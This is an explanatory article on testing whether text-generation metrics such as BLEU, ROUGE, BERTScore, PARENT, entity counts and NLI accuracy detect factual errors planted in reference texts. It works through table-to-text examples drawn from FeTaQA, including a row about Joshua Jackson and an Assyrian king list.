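# Testing whether text-generation metrics detect unfaithful output by planting errors in reference texts

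## What the test asks

Automatic metrics for text generation are programs that score machine-written text. Most compare the text with one that a person wrote for the same task. Researchers use these scores to judge whether one system writes better than another, because having people read thousands of outputs is slow and expensive. But a text can score well and still get its facts wrong. To find out how a metric responds to such mistakes, researchers take good texts, add factual errors to some of them, and measure how far the score falls.

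Take one row from a Wikipedia table of the actor Joshua Jackson's roles:

| Year | Title | Role | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | The Simpsons | Jesse Grass | Voice; episode "Lisa the Tree Hugger" |

A correct sentence about this row would be "In 2000, Joshua Jackson voiced Jesse Grass in an episode of The Simpsons." A copy with one wrong name would be "In 2000, Joshua Jackson voiced Pacey Witter in an episode of The Simpsons." Pacey Witter, Jackson's role in Dawson's Creek, appears in the same column of the table. The copy reads as smoothly as the original and shares eleven of its thirteen words.

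Whether a score drops depends on what the metric compares. If the correct sentence is the human-written reference, a string metric such as BLEU or ROUGE, which counts shared words and word sequences, would find two mismatched words. BERTScore compares word vectors from a language model, and the names of two television characters may well have similar vectors. PARENT also gives credit for wording that the table supports, and "Pacey Witter" is in the table. A count of names would include one that the reference lacks. NLI accuracy (from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another) depends on a trained classifier that can check the sentence against the table. An LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate the text, can also be given the table.

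### Faithful, true, and two kinds of error

A text is faithful if its source supports it, whether or not it is true of the world. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) make this distinction in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) analysed a news story about the contest for mayor of London that never gives the year of the election. The human-written summary and one system's summary both add "2016", which is true but unfaithful because it isn't in the story. Conversely, if the Jackson table had misprinted the year as 2001, a sentence repeating 2001 would be faithful but false.

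Data-to-text generation is the task of writing sentences from structured data such as a table. A system chooses which facts to report and then puts them into words, and it can make mistakes at either step. The reference text is the human-written text that a dataset supplies as an example of a good answer for an input.

The Jackson row comes from a dataset of this kind, *FeTaQA* (2021), which has 10,330 questions about Wikipedia tables, each with a full-sentence answer, and sets 2,003 of them aside for testing. Nan, Hsieh and colleagues took the answers from ToTTo, an earlier collection of table descriptions, and had annotators write a question that each sentence would answer.

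The source for a FeTaQA answer is the table together with the question, so support from the table alone is not enough. *R2D2* (Nan, Flores and colleagues, 2022), a paper on training table-to-text systems to make fewer factual errors, counts an answer as unfaithful if it accurately reports facts from the table that don't answer the question. The question for the Jackson table is whether he ever starred in The Simpsons, so an accurate sentence about Dawson's Creek would be unfaithful.

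Most of the errors in these tests concern entities, which are named people, places, organisations, dates, numbers and similar items. The Jackson sentence has four: the year, the actor, the character and the show. An intrinsic error, such as "Pacey Witter", misuses material that is in the source. A summary of the London story makes another intrinsic error when it calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor, because the story mentions both Khan and the mayoralty but doesn't support that description. An extrinsic error adds material that the source lacks. For example, another summary of the same story renames the candidate Zac Goldsmith "Nigel", a name that isn't in the story. In a table-to-text example from Li and colleagues, the table lists Frank Lino's name, his date and place of birth and the caption of an FBI surveillance photo, but the output calls him a criminal defence attorney.

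Researchers distinguish the two slightly differently. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) defines an extrinsic entity as one that did not appear in the source. Li and colleagues reserve "extrinsic" for statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the false copy had said "Bart Simpson", the error would be extrinsic under the first definition, because that name is not in the row, but hard to classify under the second, because the row contradicts the sentence. Sorting by where the material came from is more practical for planted errors, because whoever plants the error knows its source.

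### Why the metrics need testing

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of evaluation practice, points out that almost all commonly used metrics measure similarity to a reference. *LakeQA* (2026), a newer question-answering benchmark, lists FeTaQA's metrics for generated answers as sacreBLEU (a standardised BLEU), ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT. All five compare the answer with the reference, and none takes the table as input.

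Measuring similarity was a reasonable way to address the problem in *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), which was that existing metrics scored good paraphrases too low. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR give a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", which means the same as the reference but shares hardly any words with it. A planted error is the reverse case, with nearly the same words but a different meaning. Zhang and colleagues did test BERTScore on a set of deliberately deceptive paraphrase pairs, where it did better than other metrics. But their main evidence was a comparison of metrics on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, using the standard that "[b]etter metrics have a higher correlation with human judgments".

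Researchers usually validate a metric by correlating its scores with human ratings, but a high correlation can hide a complete lack of response to factual errors. Suppose raters give an overall mark to 200 outputs, of which 190 differ in fluency and coverage and the other ten contain a wrong name. A metric that tracks fluency and coverage but ignores names will still correlate highly with the ratings. Gehrmann and colleagues go further and question the goal of measuring overall quality, since "quality" is "vastly under-defined" and a single number cannot describe it.

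When people rate faithfulness alone, the correlations shrink. Li and colleagues reproduce figures for news summaries that put the Pearson correlation with human annotations of faithfulness at 0.10 for BLEU and 0.14 for both METEOR and ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words. The London story gives an idea of why. One system's summary turned Goldsmith into a UKIP leader called Nigel who had already won the mayoralty, yet it scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, while another, whose error was to call him a *former* candidate, scored 50.0. Such errors were common. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries they checked, though these came from systems that are now old.

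Human ratings also have weaknesses. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) notes that the same annotator can judge inconsistently from one evaluation to the next, and that people sometimes prefer a model's text to the human reference. When they do, a metric that rewards closeness to the reference can correlate negatively with readers' preferences. Planting an error removes some of this uncertainty because the experimenter knows which text is false before anyone rates the texts.

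This matters because researchers aren't always careful about what they use each metric for. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics, with BLEU and ROUGE still among the main ones. In a sample of 50 papers that the team read by hand, only 21% to 36% of metric mentions included an explanation of what the metric was meant to measure. The share of papers using LLM judges had reached 46% by 2025. Over the whole period, 679 papers used an LLM judge, and 254 of those compared it with human judgements.

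Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, therefore treat correlation as one requirement among several. Another is degradation sensitivity, which means that the score should go down when someone removes or corrupts information that matters to the task. Their experiments give some evidence that the requirements are separate. LLM judges correlated best with human ratings, but people could raise the judges' scores by changing a text's style or padding it without adding content. This weakness is different from missing a wrong name, but the correlation did not reveal it.

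### Plant, score, compare

The test itself has three steps.

1. Plant. Take texts that are faithful, normally the references, and make a copy of each with a factual error in it. Leave everything else alone.
2. Score. Run the metric on the originals and on the altered copies, with the same settings and the same comparison text.
3. Compare. If $s_i$ is the score of the original text $i$ and $s_i'$ the score of its altered copy, the average change over $n$ texts is

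$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i' - s_i).$$

For a metric where higher is better, $\bar{\Delta}$ should be clearly below zero.

An experimenter can also mix originals and altered copies in one test set and score the whole set. In R2D2, Nan and colleagues did this with the FeTaQA test set, making five versions that range from no false sentences to only false sentences. They call this contaminating the references, and the contamination level is the share of texts replaced. In machine learning, "contamination" is more familiar as a term for test questions leaking into a model's training data, but here it refers to deliberate errors whose number is known.

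They ran the test because they wanted to report that their training method made systems more faithful, and many of the metrics they would have to use as evidence had never been meant to measure faithfulness.

A fail is more informative than a pass. If only the name changed and the score stays the same or rises, the metric does not respond to that kind of error in that kind of text. This conclusion would not hold if the altered copy were still faithful, as it would be if Jackson had voiced two characters in the episode, or if the original were already wrong. The second possibility is a small concern for FeTaQA, because five evaluators rated a sample of 100 items and 95.6% of the answer ratings for faithfulness were at least 4 out of 5.

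A metric passes the test if its score falls when an error is planted, but the score might have fallen after any change to the text. For example, a faithful rewording of the Jackson sentence is "Jackson was the voice of Jesse Grass on The Simpsons in 2000." Only eight of its twelve words match the reference, compared with eleven of thirteen in the false copy. A metric that counts matching words will pass the test, because it scores the false copy below the original, but it will also score the false copy above the faithful rewording. A drop in score is therefore evidence that a metric is sensitive to facts only if it is large compared with the drop caused by harmless rewording.

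A pass also covers only the kinds of error that were planted. Nan and colleagues planted wrong entities, and they say a more rigorous study would include wrong relations between entities. A drop in a metric's average score over two thousand sentences also does not guarantee that a single false sentence could be identified by its score.

### The line of work

Gehrmann and colleagues trace the idea of writing tests for metrics in part to a 2004 proposal by Lin and Och that a metric should always rank a human reference above system outputs. In 2020, Gabriel and colleagues planted up to three factual errors in each of a set of news and dialogue summaries, and set out conditions that a factuality metric should meet. AdvFact followed in 2021 with 24 sets of altered texts, and R2D2 applied the method to tables in 2022. In 2023, BUMP added 889 pairs with errors written by people rather than programs.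 Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026), in *CTest-Metric*, plant errors in reports on CT scans, and *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) uses a language model to degrade reference translations and summaries to set levels. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), who presented a first version of *Can We Trust the Judges?* at a workshop in 2025, start from correct answers to search questions and produce four increasingly wrong versions of each.

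## How the metrics compute their scores

Nan and colleagues illustrate their way of planting errors with a FeTaQA question about early Assyrian kings. Without the Akkadian spellings and the earliest kings, the table reads:

| King | Reign | Succession |
|---|---|---|
| Erishum I | c. 1905 BC – c. 1867 BC | Son of Ilu-shuma |
| Ikunum | c. 1867 BC – c. 1860 BC | Brother of Erishum I, son of Ilu-shuma |
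| Sargon I | c. 1860 BC – c. 1821 BC | Son of Ikunum |
| Puzur-Ashur II | c. 1821 BC – c. 1813 BC | Son of Sargon I |
| Naram-Sin | c. 1813 BC – c. 1769 BC | Son of Puzur-Ashur II |

The question is whom Sargon succeeded as a son and whom he preceded as a father. The reference answer begins "On the Assyrian King List," continues "Sargon appears as the son and successor of Ikunum," and ends "and the father and predecessor of Puzur-Ashur II." The false version replaces "Puzur-Ashur II" with "Erishum I", a name from the same column.

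Each sentence has 25 tokens, counting the two commas and the full stop. Only the 23rd and 24th tokens differ. All the scores below use this count, though real programs split text in slightly different ways.

### Matching words: BLEU, ROUGE, TER and METEOR

BLEU measures how much of a candidate text's wording also occurs in a reference text. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced it for machine translation, on the principle that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. It compares n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. For a candidate that repeats "the" seven times, scored against "The cat is on the mat", this limit lowers $p_1$ from 7/7 to 2/7.

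In the false sentence, 23 of the 25 single tokens match. Of the 24 two-token runs, three contain part of the wrong name ("of Erishum", "Erishum I" and "I" with the full stop), so 21 match. The wrong name also spoils three of the 23 three-token runs and three of the 22 four-token runs. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP):

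$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c > r\\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the candidate and $r$ the length of the reference. Both are 25, so the penalty is $e^0 = 1$, and

$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\tfrac{23}{25}\cdot\tfrac{21}{24}\cdot\tfrac{20}{23}\cdot\tfrac{19}{22}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.882.$$

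The false sentence scores 88.2 on BLEU's usual scale of 0 to 100, which is extremely high for this metric. In tests by Papineni and colleagues on about 500 news sentences, a human translator scored 25.7 against two reference translations and 34.7 against four.

As with the Jackson sentence, harmless edits can lower the score more than the false name does. Replacing "appears as" with "was both" while keeping the right kings also changes two tokens, but these are in the middle of the sentence and so belong to more n-grams. The edit breaks four of the three-token runs and five of the four-token runs, and BLEU falls to 84.7. The freer version "According to the Assyrian King List, Sargon succeeded his father Ikunum, and his son Puzur-Ashur II succeeded him" gets every fact right but scores only about 27, partly because its 21 tokens incur a brevity penalty of 0.83. The position of the error matters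 particularly for R2D2, because its procedure for choosing which name to replace favours names near the end of the sentence.

BLEU is also a score for a whole test set. The program adds up the matching n-grams of all the sentences, divides by the total number of n-grams, and then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions. Papineni and colleagues expected scores for single sentences to differ from human judgements. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, note that a sentence-level BLEU is zero whenever one of the four precisions is zero, however good the rest of the sentence is. The change in BLEU in a planted-error test is therefore normally the difference between two test-set scores, not an average of differences between pairs.

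ROUGE, a family of scores from research on summaries, measures recall, the share of the reference that also appears in the candidate, whereas BLEU measures precision. ROUGE-1 counts single tokens, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent tokens. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of tokens that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The false sentence scores 92.0 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, and 87.5 on ROUGE-2. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L agree because replacing one name with another leaves the other words in the same order. Many programs report an F-score that combines precision and recall, but here it equals recall because the two texts are the same length.

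*A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defines the translation edit rate (TER) as the smallest number of edits that would turn the candidate into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words to another place, and all edits count equally. A lower score is better. The false sentence needs two replacements, so its TER is 2/25, or 8%.

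One of the paper's examples has the reference "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times". The candidate, "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times", is a nearly perfect paraphrase that omits only the detail that the newspaper is American. It needs four edits for 13 words, a TER of 31%, which is almost four times the rate for a sentence that names the wrong king.

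Snover and colleagues knew that TER ignores meaning, so they tried a human-targeted version, HTER, in which an annotator edits the candidate until it is fluent and means the same as the reference. The program then counts the edits needed to turn the candidate into this new text. "Was both" would add no edits, while "Erishum I" would still add two. In their experiment, this lowered the error rate from 49.6% to 33.5%, so about a third of what TER had counted as error was acceptable wording. But the annotators needed three to seven minutes per sentence, which defeats much of the purpose of an automatic metric.

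METEOR is more lenient about ordinary words. It pairs off the tokens of the two texts in stages: first identical words, then words with the same stem, then synonyms. From the number of pairs it computes precision $P$ and recall $R$, and combines them in a mean that gives recall most of the weight. It then subtracts a penalty for broken word order:

$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10PR}{R+9P}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^{3}\right)$$

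A chunk is an unbroken run of matched tokens. The false sentence has 23 matches in two chunks. The first is the 22 tokens before the wrong name, and the second is the full stop after it. $P$ and $R$ are both 0.92, the penalty is about 0.0003, and the score is 92.0. Even an identical text has one chunk, so the penalty never reaches zero and the text scores just under 100.

METEOR's stem and synonym stages correctly do not match "Erishum" with "Puzur-Ashur" when one replaces the other. But the original METEOR lowers the score no more for a wrong king's name than for any other unmatched word. Zhang and colleagues note that a later version, METEOR 1.5, weights content words and function words differently, which could make names count for more.

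### Comparing word vectors: BERTScore

BERTScore replaces exact matching with degrees of similarity. A language model such as BERT turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. The program then compares every token of the candidate with every token of the reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Each token keeps only its best match. If the reference has $k$ tokens and the candidate $m$, and $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity between token $i$ of the reference and token $j$ of the candidate, then

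$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j}\,\text{sim}(i,j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{i}\,\text{sim}(i,j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Zhang and colleagues call this greedy matching, and they recommend $F$ as the score to report.

A wrong name gets a high similarity here because BERT learns largely by predicting hidden words from the words around them, so names that can fill the same gap tend to end up with similar vectors. "Puzur-Ashur II" and "Erishum I" are both names of Assyrian kings, and in this pair both follow the words "father and predecessor of", which brings their vectors closer still. Greedy matching can only raise the false name's score further, because "Erishum" doesn't have to match the name it replaced. If its vector is closer to that of "Ikunum", the program uses that match, even though "Ikunum" already has a match.

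Averaging then dilutes what difference is left. Suppose the 23 unchanged tokens have a similarity of 1 with their counterparts and the two new ones have a best match of $s$. Then

$$P = \frac{23 + 2s}{25}.$$

With $s = 0.8$ the precision is 98.4. With $s = 0$, meaning that the model found no resemblance between the kings' names, it would still be 92. This estimate leaves out the slight shift in the vectors of the unchanged words when a neighbour changes, which lowers the score a little. It also ignores that BERT splits rare words into pieces, so "Puzur-Ashur" would count as several tokens and weigh more in the average than a common word does. Even so, one error counts less in a longer text.

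Zhang and colleagues found this weakness themselves. They ranked 560 pairs of German-to-English translations and references from most to least similar, once by human score, once by BERTScore and once by BLEU. One reference described poor knowledge of the German language as an obstacle to finding work, but the translation said "English" instead. People ranked this pair 558th, while BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another translation gave the wrong day for Hungary closing its border, Tuesday instead of Monday. People ranked that pair 413th, BERTScore 135th and BLEU 55th. BERTScore can also rank a faithful translation too low. When a translation gave the height of a man "5ft 11in tall" as 1.80 metres, people ranked the pair 124th and BERTScore ranked it 551st. Zhang and colleagues picked these pairs because the rankings disagreed, so the examples show that such failures happen but not how often.

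One option in BERTScore would counteract the dilution. It weights each token by its inverse document frequency (idf), which is high for tokens that occur in few references:

$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\frac{\text{number of references containing } w}{\text{number of references}}.$$

In the FeTaQA test set, a name that occurs in only one of the 2,003 references would have a weight of 7.6, and a word that occurs in half of them would have a weight of 0.7, so a wrong king's name could count about eleven times as much as a common word. In the translation experiments, though, the weighting sometimes helped a little and sometimes didn't help, so Zhang and colleagues left it out of most of their later tests.

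BERTScore can be reported raw or rescaled, and readers need to know which. Raw scores are clustered near the top of the range, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge on their software's page that with the RoBERTa model good and bad texts get very similar scores. They therefore score a million pairs of random sentences, take the average $b$ as a baseline, and convert each raw score $F$ to $(F-b)/(1-b)$. For one set of German-to-English translations, this turns a raw score of 0.943 into 0.664, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. With that baseline, a raw drop of 0.01 becomes a drop of about 0.06. Rescaling changes the size of a drop but not the order of the texts, so a small drop in BERTScore might reflect the scale as much as a lack of sensitivity.

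### Adding the table: PARENT

PARENT is a metric for cases where the reference itself goes beyond the table. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, worked with WikiBio, a dataset that pairs the fact boxes of Wikipedia biographies with sentences from the articles. They found that 62% of the references contained information that was not in the table. Their example is the drummer Michael Dahlquist. His table gives his dates, his birth in Seattle, his death in Skokie and his occupation, while the reference also says that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm, which no system could know from the table. They compared three invented outputs, identical up to the word "drummer":

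| After "was a drummer" | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| (nothing) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU gives the highest score to the only false sentence because its wording is closest to the reference. PARENT gives that sentence its lowest score, and its highest score to the sentence that adds a correct fact from the table.

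PARENT estimates whether the table supports an n-gram $g$, which Dhingra and colleagues call the entailment probability $w(g)$. In the simpler of their two versions, this is the share of the n-gram's words that appear in the table's cells or column names. The other version learns from pairs of tables and texts which words tend to go with which table entries, so a word can raise the estimate without appearing in the table. Neither version checks which row a word comes from or how it relates to the words around it.

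Entailed precision is like BLEU's precision except for what happens to n-grams that are missing from the reference. A matching n-gram earns 1 and a missing one earns $w(g)$, where BLEU would give it 0:

$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_{g\in G}\left[\Pr(g\in R) + \Pr(g\notin R)\,w(g)\right]\#_G(g)}{\sum_{g\in G}\#_G(g)}$$

$G$ is the generated text, $R$ is the reference, $\#_G(g)$ is the number of times the $n$-gram $g$ occurs in $G$, and $\Pr(g \in R)$ is the share of those occurrences that have a match in the reference. As in BLEU, the final precision is the geometric mean of the $n$-gram precisions for $n$ from 1 to 4.

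The wrong king's name regains almost all of its credit because "Erishum" and "I" are both in the table, so all 25 single tokens earn full marks. Among the longer n-grams, "of Erishum" and "Erishum I" also earn 1, and only those containing "and", "predecessor" or the full stop earn less. The four precisions are 1, 0.979, 0.971 and 0.955. Their geometric mean is 97.6 out of 100, compared with 88.2 for BLEU. "Erishum I" earns credit under the same rule as "from Seattle, Washington", because the words in both phrases are missing from the reference but present in the table.

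So most of the penalty has to come from recall, which has two parts. Recall against the reference asks how many of the reference's n-grams the text contains, with each weighted by $w(g)$ so that material like "Silkworm" hardly counts:

$$E_r^n(R) = \frac{\sum_{g\in R}\#_{G,R}(g)\,w(g)}{\sum_{g\in R}\#_R(g)\,w(g)}$$

where $\#_{G,R}(g)$ is the smaller of the n-gram's counts in the two texts. This weighting makes a missing name more expensive than it is in ROUGE. Only eight of the 25 tokens in the king sentence occur in the table: "King", "Sargon", "son", "of" twice, "Ikunum", "Puzur-Ashur" and "II". The false sentence lacks two of the eight, so its recall for single tokens is 75%, whereas ROUGE-1 gave it 92%. Over all four lengths of n-gram the recall is 71.4.

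Recall against the table asks how much of the table the text covers. For each of the $K$ cells it takes the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the cell $r_k$ and the text, divides by the length of the cell, and averages:

$$E_r(T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{LCS}(r_k, G)}{|r_k|}$$

This is 39.7 for the correct sentence and 42.3 for the false one. The false sentence no longer matches the cell "Puzur-Ashur II", but it does match "Erishum I". The "I" in "Erishum I" also completes the match with the cell "Sargon I", which the correct sentence only half matches.

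PARENT combines the two recalls as $E_r = E_r(R)^{1-\lambda}E_r(T)^{\lambda}$, and its final score is the F-score of $E_p$ and $E_r$. The weight $\lambda$ can be tuned on human ratings. Without ratings, Dhingra and colleagues set $1-\lambda$ to the share of the source table that the reference covers, which makes $\lambda$ about 0.6 for the king sentence. The next table gives the results for four endings. Two of them use names that aren't in the source table: "Sargon II", which Nan and colleagues' table-to-text model generated at this point in the sentence, and Shalmaneser V, who ruled Assyria about a thousand years later.

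| Name at the end | BLEU | Entailed precision | Recall, reference | Recall, table | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzur-Ashur II (correct) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 39.7 | 72.8 |
| Erishum I | 88.2 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 42.3 | 67.9 |
| Sargon II | 90.2 | 98.1 | 75.8 | 36.3 | 65.1 |
| Shalmaneser V | 88.2 | 90.3 | 71.4 | 29.7 | 57.4 |

PARENT gives the correct sentence only 72.8 because the sentence doesn't repeat the whole table. Replacing the right king with Erishum I lowers the score by 4.9 points. The change in precision alone would have lowered it by 0.6, so nearly all of the penalty comes from the reference. Using Shalmaneser V instead lowers the score by 15.4 points, three times as much, although BLEU gives the two names the same score. PARENT is therefore much more sensitive to an extrinsic error, the kind in the Grateful Dead sentence, than to an intrinsic one. "Sargon II" is an extrinsic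 error too, but precision penalizes it less because "Sargon" and "II" both occur in the table, in different rows.

These numbers are specific to the five rows and would change with the full table. A longer table would probably make PARENT less sensitive to planted errors. A single sentence covers only a small part of a list of forty kings, which makes $\lambda$ large and gives reference recall little weight. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the reference recall of 71.4 would lower the combined recall by only about 3%, compared with 13% at 0.6. Anyone who reports PARENT in a planted-error test should say how they set $\lambda$.

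### Counting entities

Instead of spreading its attention over all the words, an entity measure looks only at the names. A program called a named entity recogniser marks the entities in each text, and a second step checks where else they occur. Nan and colleagues define five percentages. Suppose that the recogniser finds just the three kings in each sentence, and that "Sargon" counts as a match for "Sargon I" in the table. Then the scores are:

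| Measure | What it counts | Correct | Erishum I | Sargon II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference coverage (RC) | Reference entities that are also in the output | 100 | 67 | 67 |
| Ref-hit, input-hit (RI) | Output entities in both reference and table | 100 | 67 | 67 |
| Ref-hit, input-miss (RM) | Output entities in the reference only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ref-miss, input-hit (MI) | Output entities in the table only | 0 | 33 | 0 |
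| Ref-miss, input-miss (MM) | Output entities in neither | 0 | 0 | 33 |

The last four measures add up to 100 because each entity in the output falls into exactly one of them. A single wrong name moves the score by a third, compared with an eighth for BLEU. The measures also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic errors, since "Erishum I" raises MI and "Sargon II" raises MM.

These figures depend on which phrases the recogniser marks as entities. If it also marked "Assyrian King List", there would be four entities and the wrong name would count for a quarter. That phrase is in the question and the reference but not in the table, so it would probably fall under RM, and the faithful sentence would no longer score 100 on RI.

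A rise in MI doesn't prove that a sentence is false. MI would also rise if an answer correctly added that Ikunum was the brother of Erishum I, and Nan and colleagues describe the measure as picking up "wrong or unnecessary" entities. A sentence that made Sargon the son of Puzur-Ashur II and the father of Ikunum would reverse the family relationships, but all five scores would still be perfect because it would contain exactly the right names.

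Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View*, also count entities, but with two measures that need only the table and no reference. The first is the share of table records that the text covers. The second is the hallucination ratio, the number of entities in the text that match no record, divided by the number of words. An entity matches a record if it is identical to the record's value or, for names, if its words appear in the same order within that value, ignoring common words like "of".

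Three annotators checked a sample of 400 tables and texts and agreed that 93.7% of the entities the program had flagged were hallucinated. That is good precision, but it doesn't cover entities the program didn't flag. "Erishum I" matches a record exactly, so the false king sentence has a hallucination ratio of zero, the same as the correct one. "Sargon II" would give a ratio of 1/25. Liu and colleagues warn that the measure may also miss invented content that isn't an entity, so they had people mark all hallucinated words when they compared systems.

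### Classifying the sentence: NLI accuracy

Unlike the scores described so far, NLI accuracy is meant to depend on what the whole sentence claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables*, needed a metric for sentences such as "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico". The "1" comes from a subtraction and may not appear in the table, so matching words or extracting facts one by one would not confirm the sentence.

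Their method first turns the table into text by going through the cells row by row and putting them into a template. The row for Puzur-Ashur II might become "the king is Puzur-Ashur II, the succession is Son of Sargon I". A classifier called Table-BERT then takes this text and the generated sentence and outputs a probability that the sentence follows. It learned the task from TabFact, a collection of statements about Wikipedia tables in which some are true and some false. A sentence passes if the probability is above 0.5, and the score is the share of sentences that pass:

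$$\text{NLI-Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\,p(Y_i \mid T_i) > 0.5\,\right]$$

where $Y_i$ is a sentence, $T_i$ its table, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

For the king sentence, the classifier would have to connect Sargon with the row for Sargon I, find his son in the row below, and reject Erishum I, who appears twice in the table. If it classifies both the original and the corrupted sentence correctly, the score falls from 1 to 0. The 23 correct tokens don't dilute the error because they add nothing to the score by themselves. This is the main reason to expect NLI accuracy to change more than any score that averages over words.

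Because of the threshold, however, the score doesn't reflect the size of a change in probability. If the probability falls from 0.95 for the correct sentence to 0.55 for the false one, the score stays the same, but if it falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the score changes completely. These distortions partly average out over a large test set, but the score for a single sentence is a poor guide to how confident the classifier was.

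NLI accuracy depends on how good its classifier is, and Chen and colleagues say that theirs is imperfect and its scores therefore inaccurate. They pair it with a second measure, SP-Acc (from semantic parsing), which translates the sentence into a small program, runs it on the table and checks whether the result is true. In their experience, SP-Acc is more sensitive to errors in numbers and calculations, and NLI accuracy to errors of meaning. NLI accuracy is also defined using only the table and the sentence, so on FeTaQA it leaves out the question. "Naram-Sin was the son of Puzur-Ashur II" should therefore pass, even though it doesn't answer the question about Sargon and is unfaithful by R2D2's standard.

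### Which texts each metric needs

The metrics require different inputs, which limits where each can be used. The last column gives the scores of the correct king sentence and the false one.

| Metric | Reference | Table | Correct, then false |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | yes | no | 100, 88.2 |
| ROUGE-1 / 2 / L | yes | no | 100, then 92.0 / 87.5 / 92.0 |
| TER (lower is better) | yes | no | 0, 8 |
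| METEOR | yes | no | just under 100, 92.0 |
| BERTScore, not rescaled | yes | no | 100, about 92 or more |
| PARENT | yes | yes | 72.8, 67.9 |
| Reference coverage (RC) | yes | no | 100, 67 |
| RI, RM, MI, MM | yes | yes | MI: 0, 33 |
| Hallucination ratio (lower is better) | no | yes | 0, 0 |
| NLI-Acc | no | yes | 100, 0 if the classifier is right |

A metric that uses only the reference treats the reference as the truth. This works for the king sentence, because the reference is faithful and there is one right answer. It causes problems in datasets like WikiBio, where the reference often contains unsupported facts, and Chen and colleagues' LogicNLG, where the reference is only one of many correct sentences the table supports. Metrics that use only the table avoid these problems and can also score new output that has no reference.

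When the source is a text, any reference-based metric can compare the output with it. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 metrics on summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking, puts the source text where the reference would normally go. It uses the precision version of BERTScore, which did better than the alternatives in early trials. That is plausible, since a summary should contain nothing that is missing from the article but need not repeat all of it, and recall would penalise it for being short. *TRUE* leaves data-to-text generation for later work. To use BLEU or BERTScore this way on the table of Assyrian kings, someone would first have to write the table out as text, and the score would depend partly on their wording.

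## Writing the false versions of the references

The Sargon reference alone can yield several false sentences, and a test on FeTaQA's full test set needs about two thousand. A program, a person or a language model can write them. The methods differ mainly in how sure the experimenter can be that each sentence is false and how closely the errors resemble the ones that systems make.

### Swapping names within a column

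R2D2's knowledge-based method uses the layout of the table. Nan and colleagues illustrate it with the Sargon sentence:

1. A named entity recogniser marks every entity in the reference.
2. The program picks one of them, with a preference for those near the end of the sentence. Here it picks "Puzur-Ashur II".
3. It finds the table column that contains this entity, which is "King".
4. It takes another value from that column, such as "Erishum I", and puts it in place of the original name.

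The preference for late entities comes from R2D2's main purpose, which was to train a model to spot replaced words. The model reads from left to right, so it has more context when the replacement comes late. This doesn't matter for testing metrics, and picking entities evenly across positions would be fairer because an error at the very end of a sentence changes fewer of the n-grams that BLEU counts.

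The values in a column are usually the same kind of thing, so the new name fits the sentence and nobody has to search for a comparable one. Every error planted this way is intrinsic, because the new name comes from the table. Testing how a metric responds to invented names requires another method. The program also can't replace entities that aren't in the table, which make up 5.8% of the entities in FeTaQA's test references by Nan and colleagues' count.

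In the illustration, the candidates to replace "Puzur-Ashur II" are Erishum I, Ikunum, Sargon I and Naram-Sin. Ikunum and Sargon I make poor test items, because the first would be both Sargon's father and his son, and the second would be his own father. A reader can reject both sentences without seeing the table, so a metric might give them low scores just because they are absurd. Excluding names that already occur in the sentence solves this.

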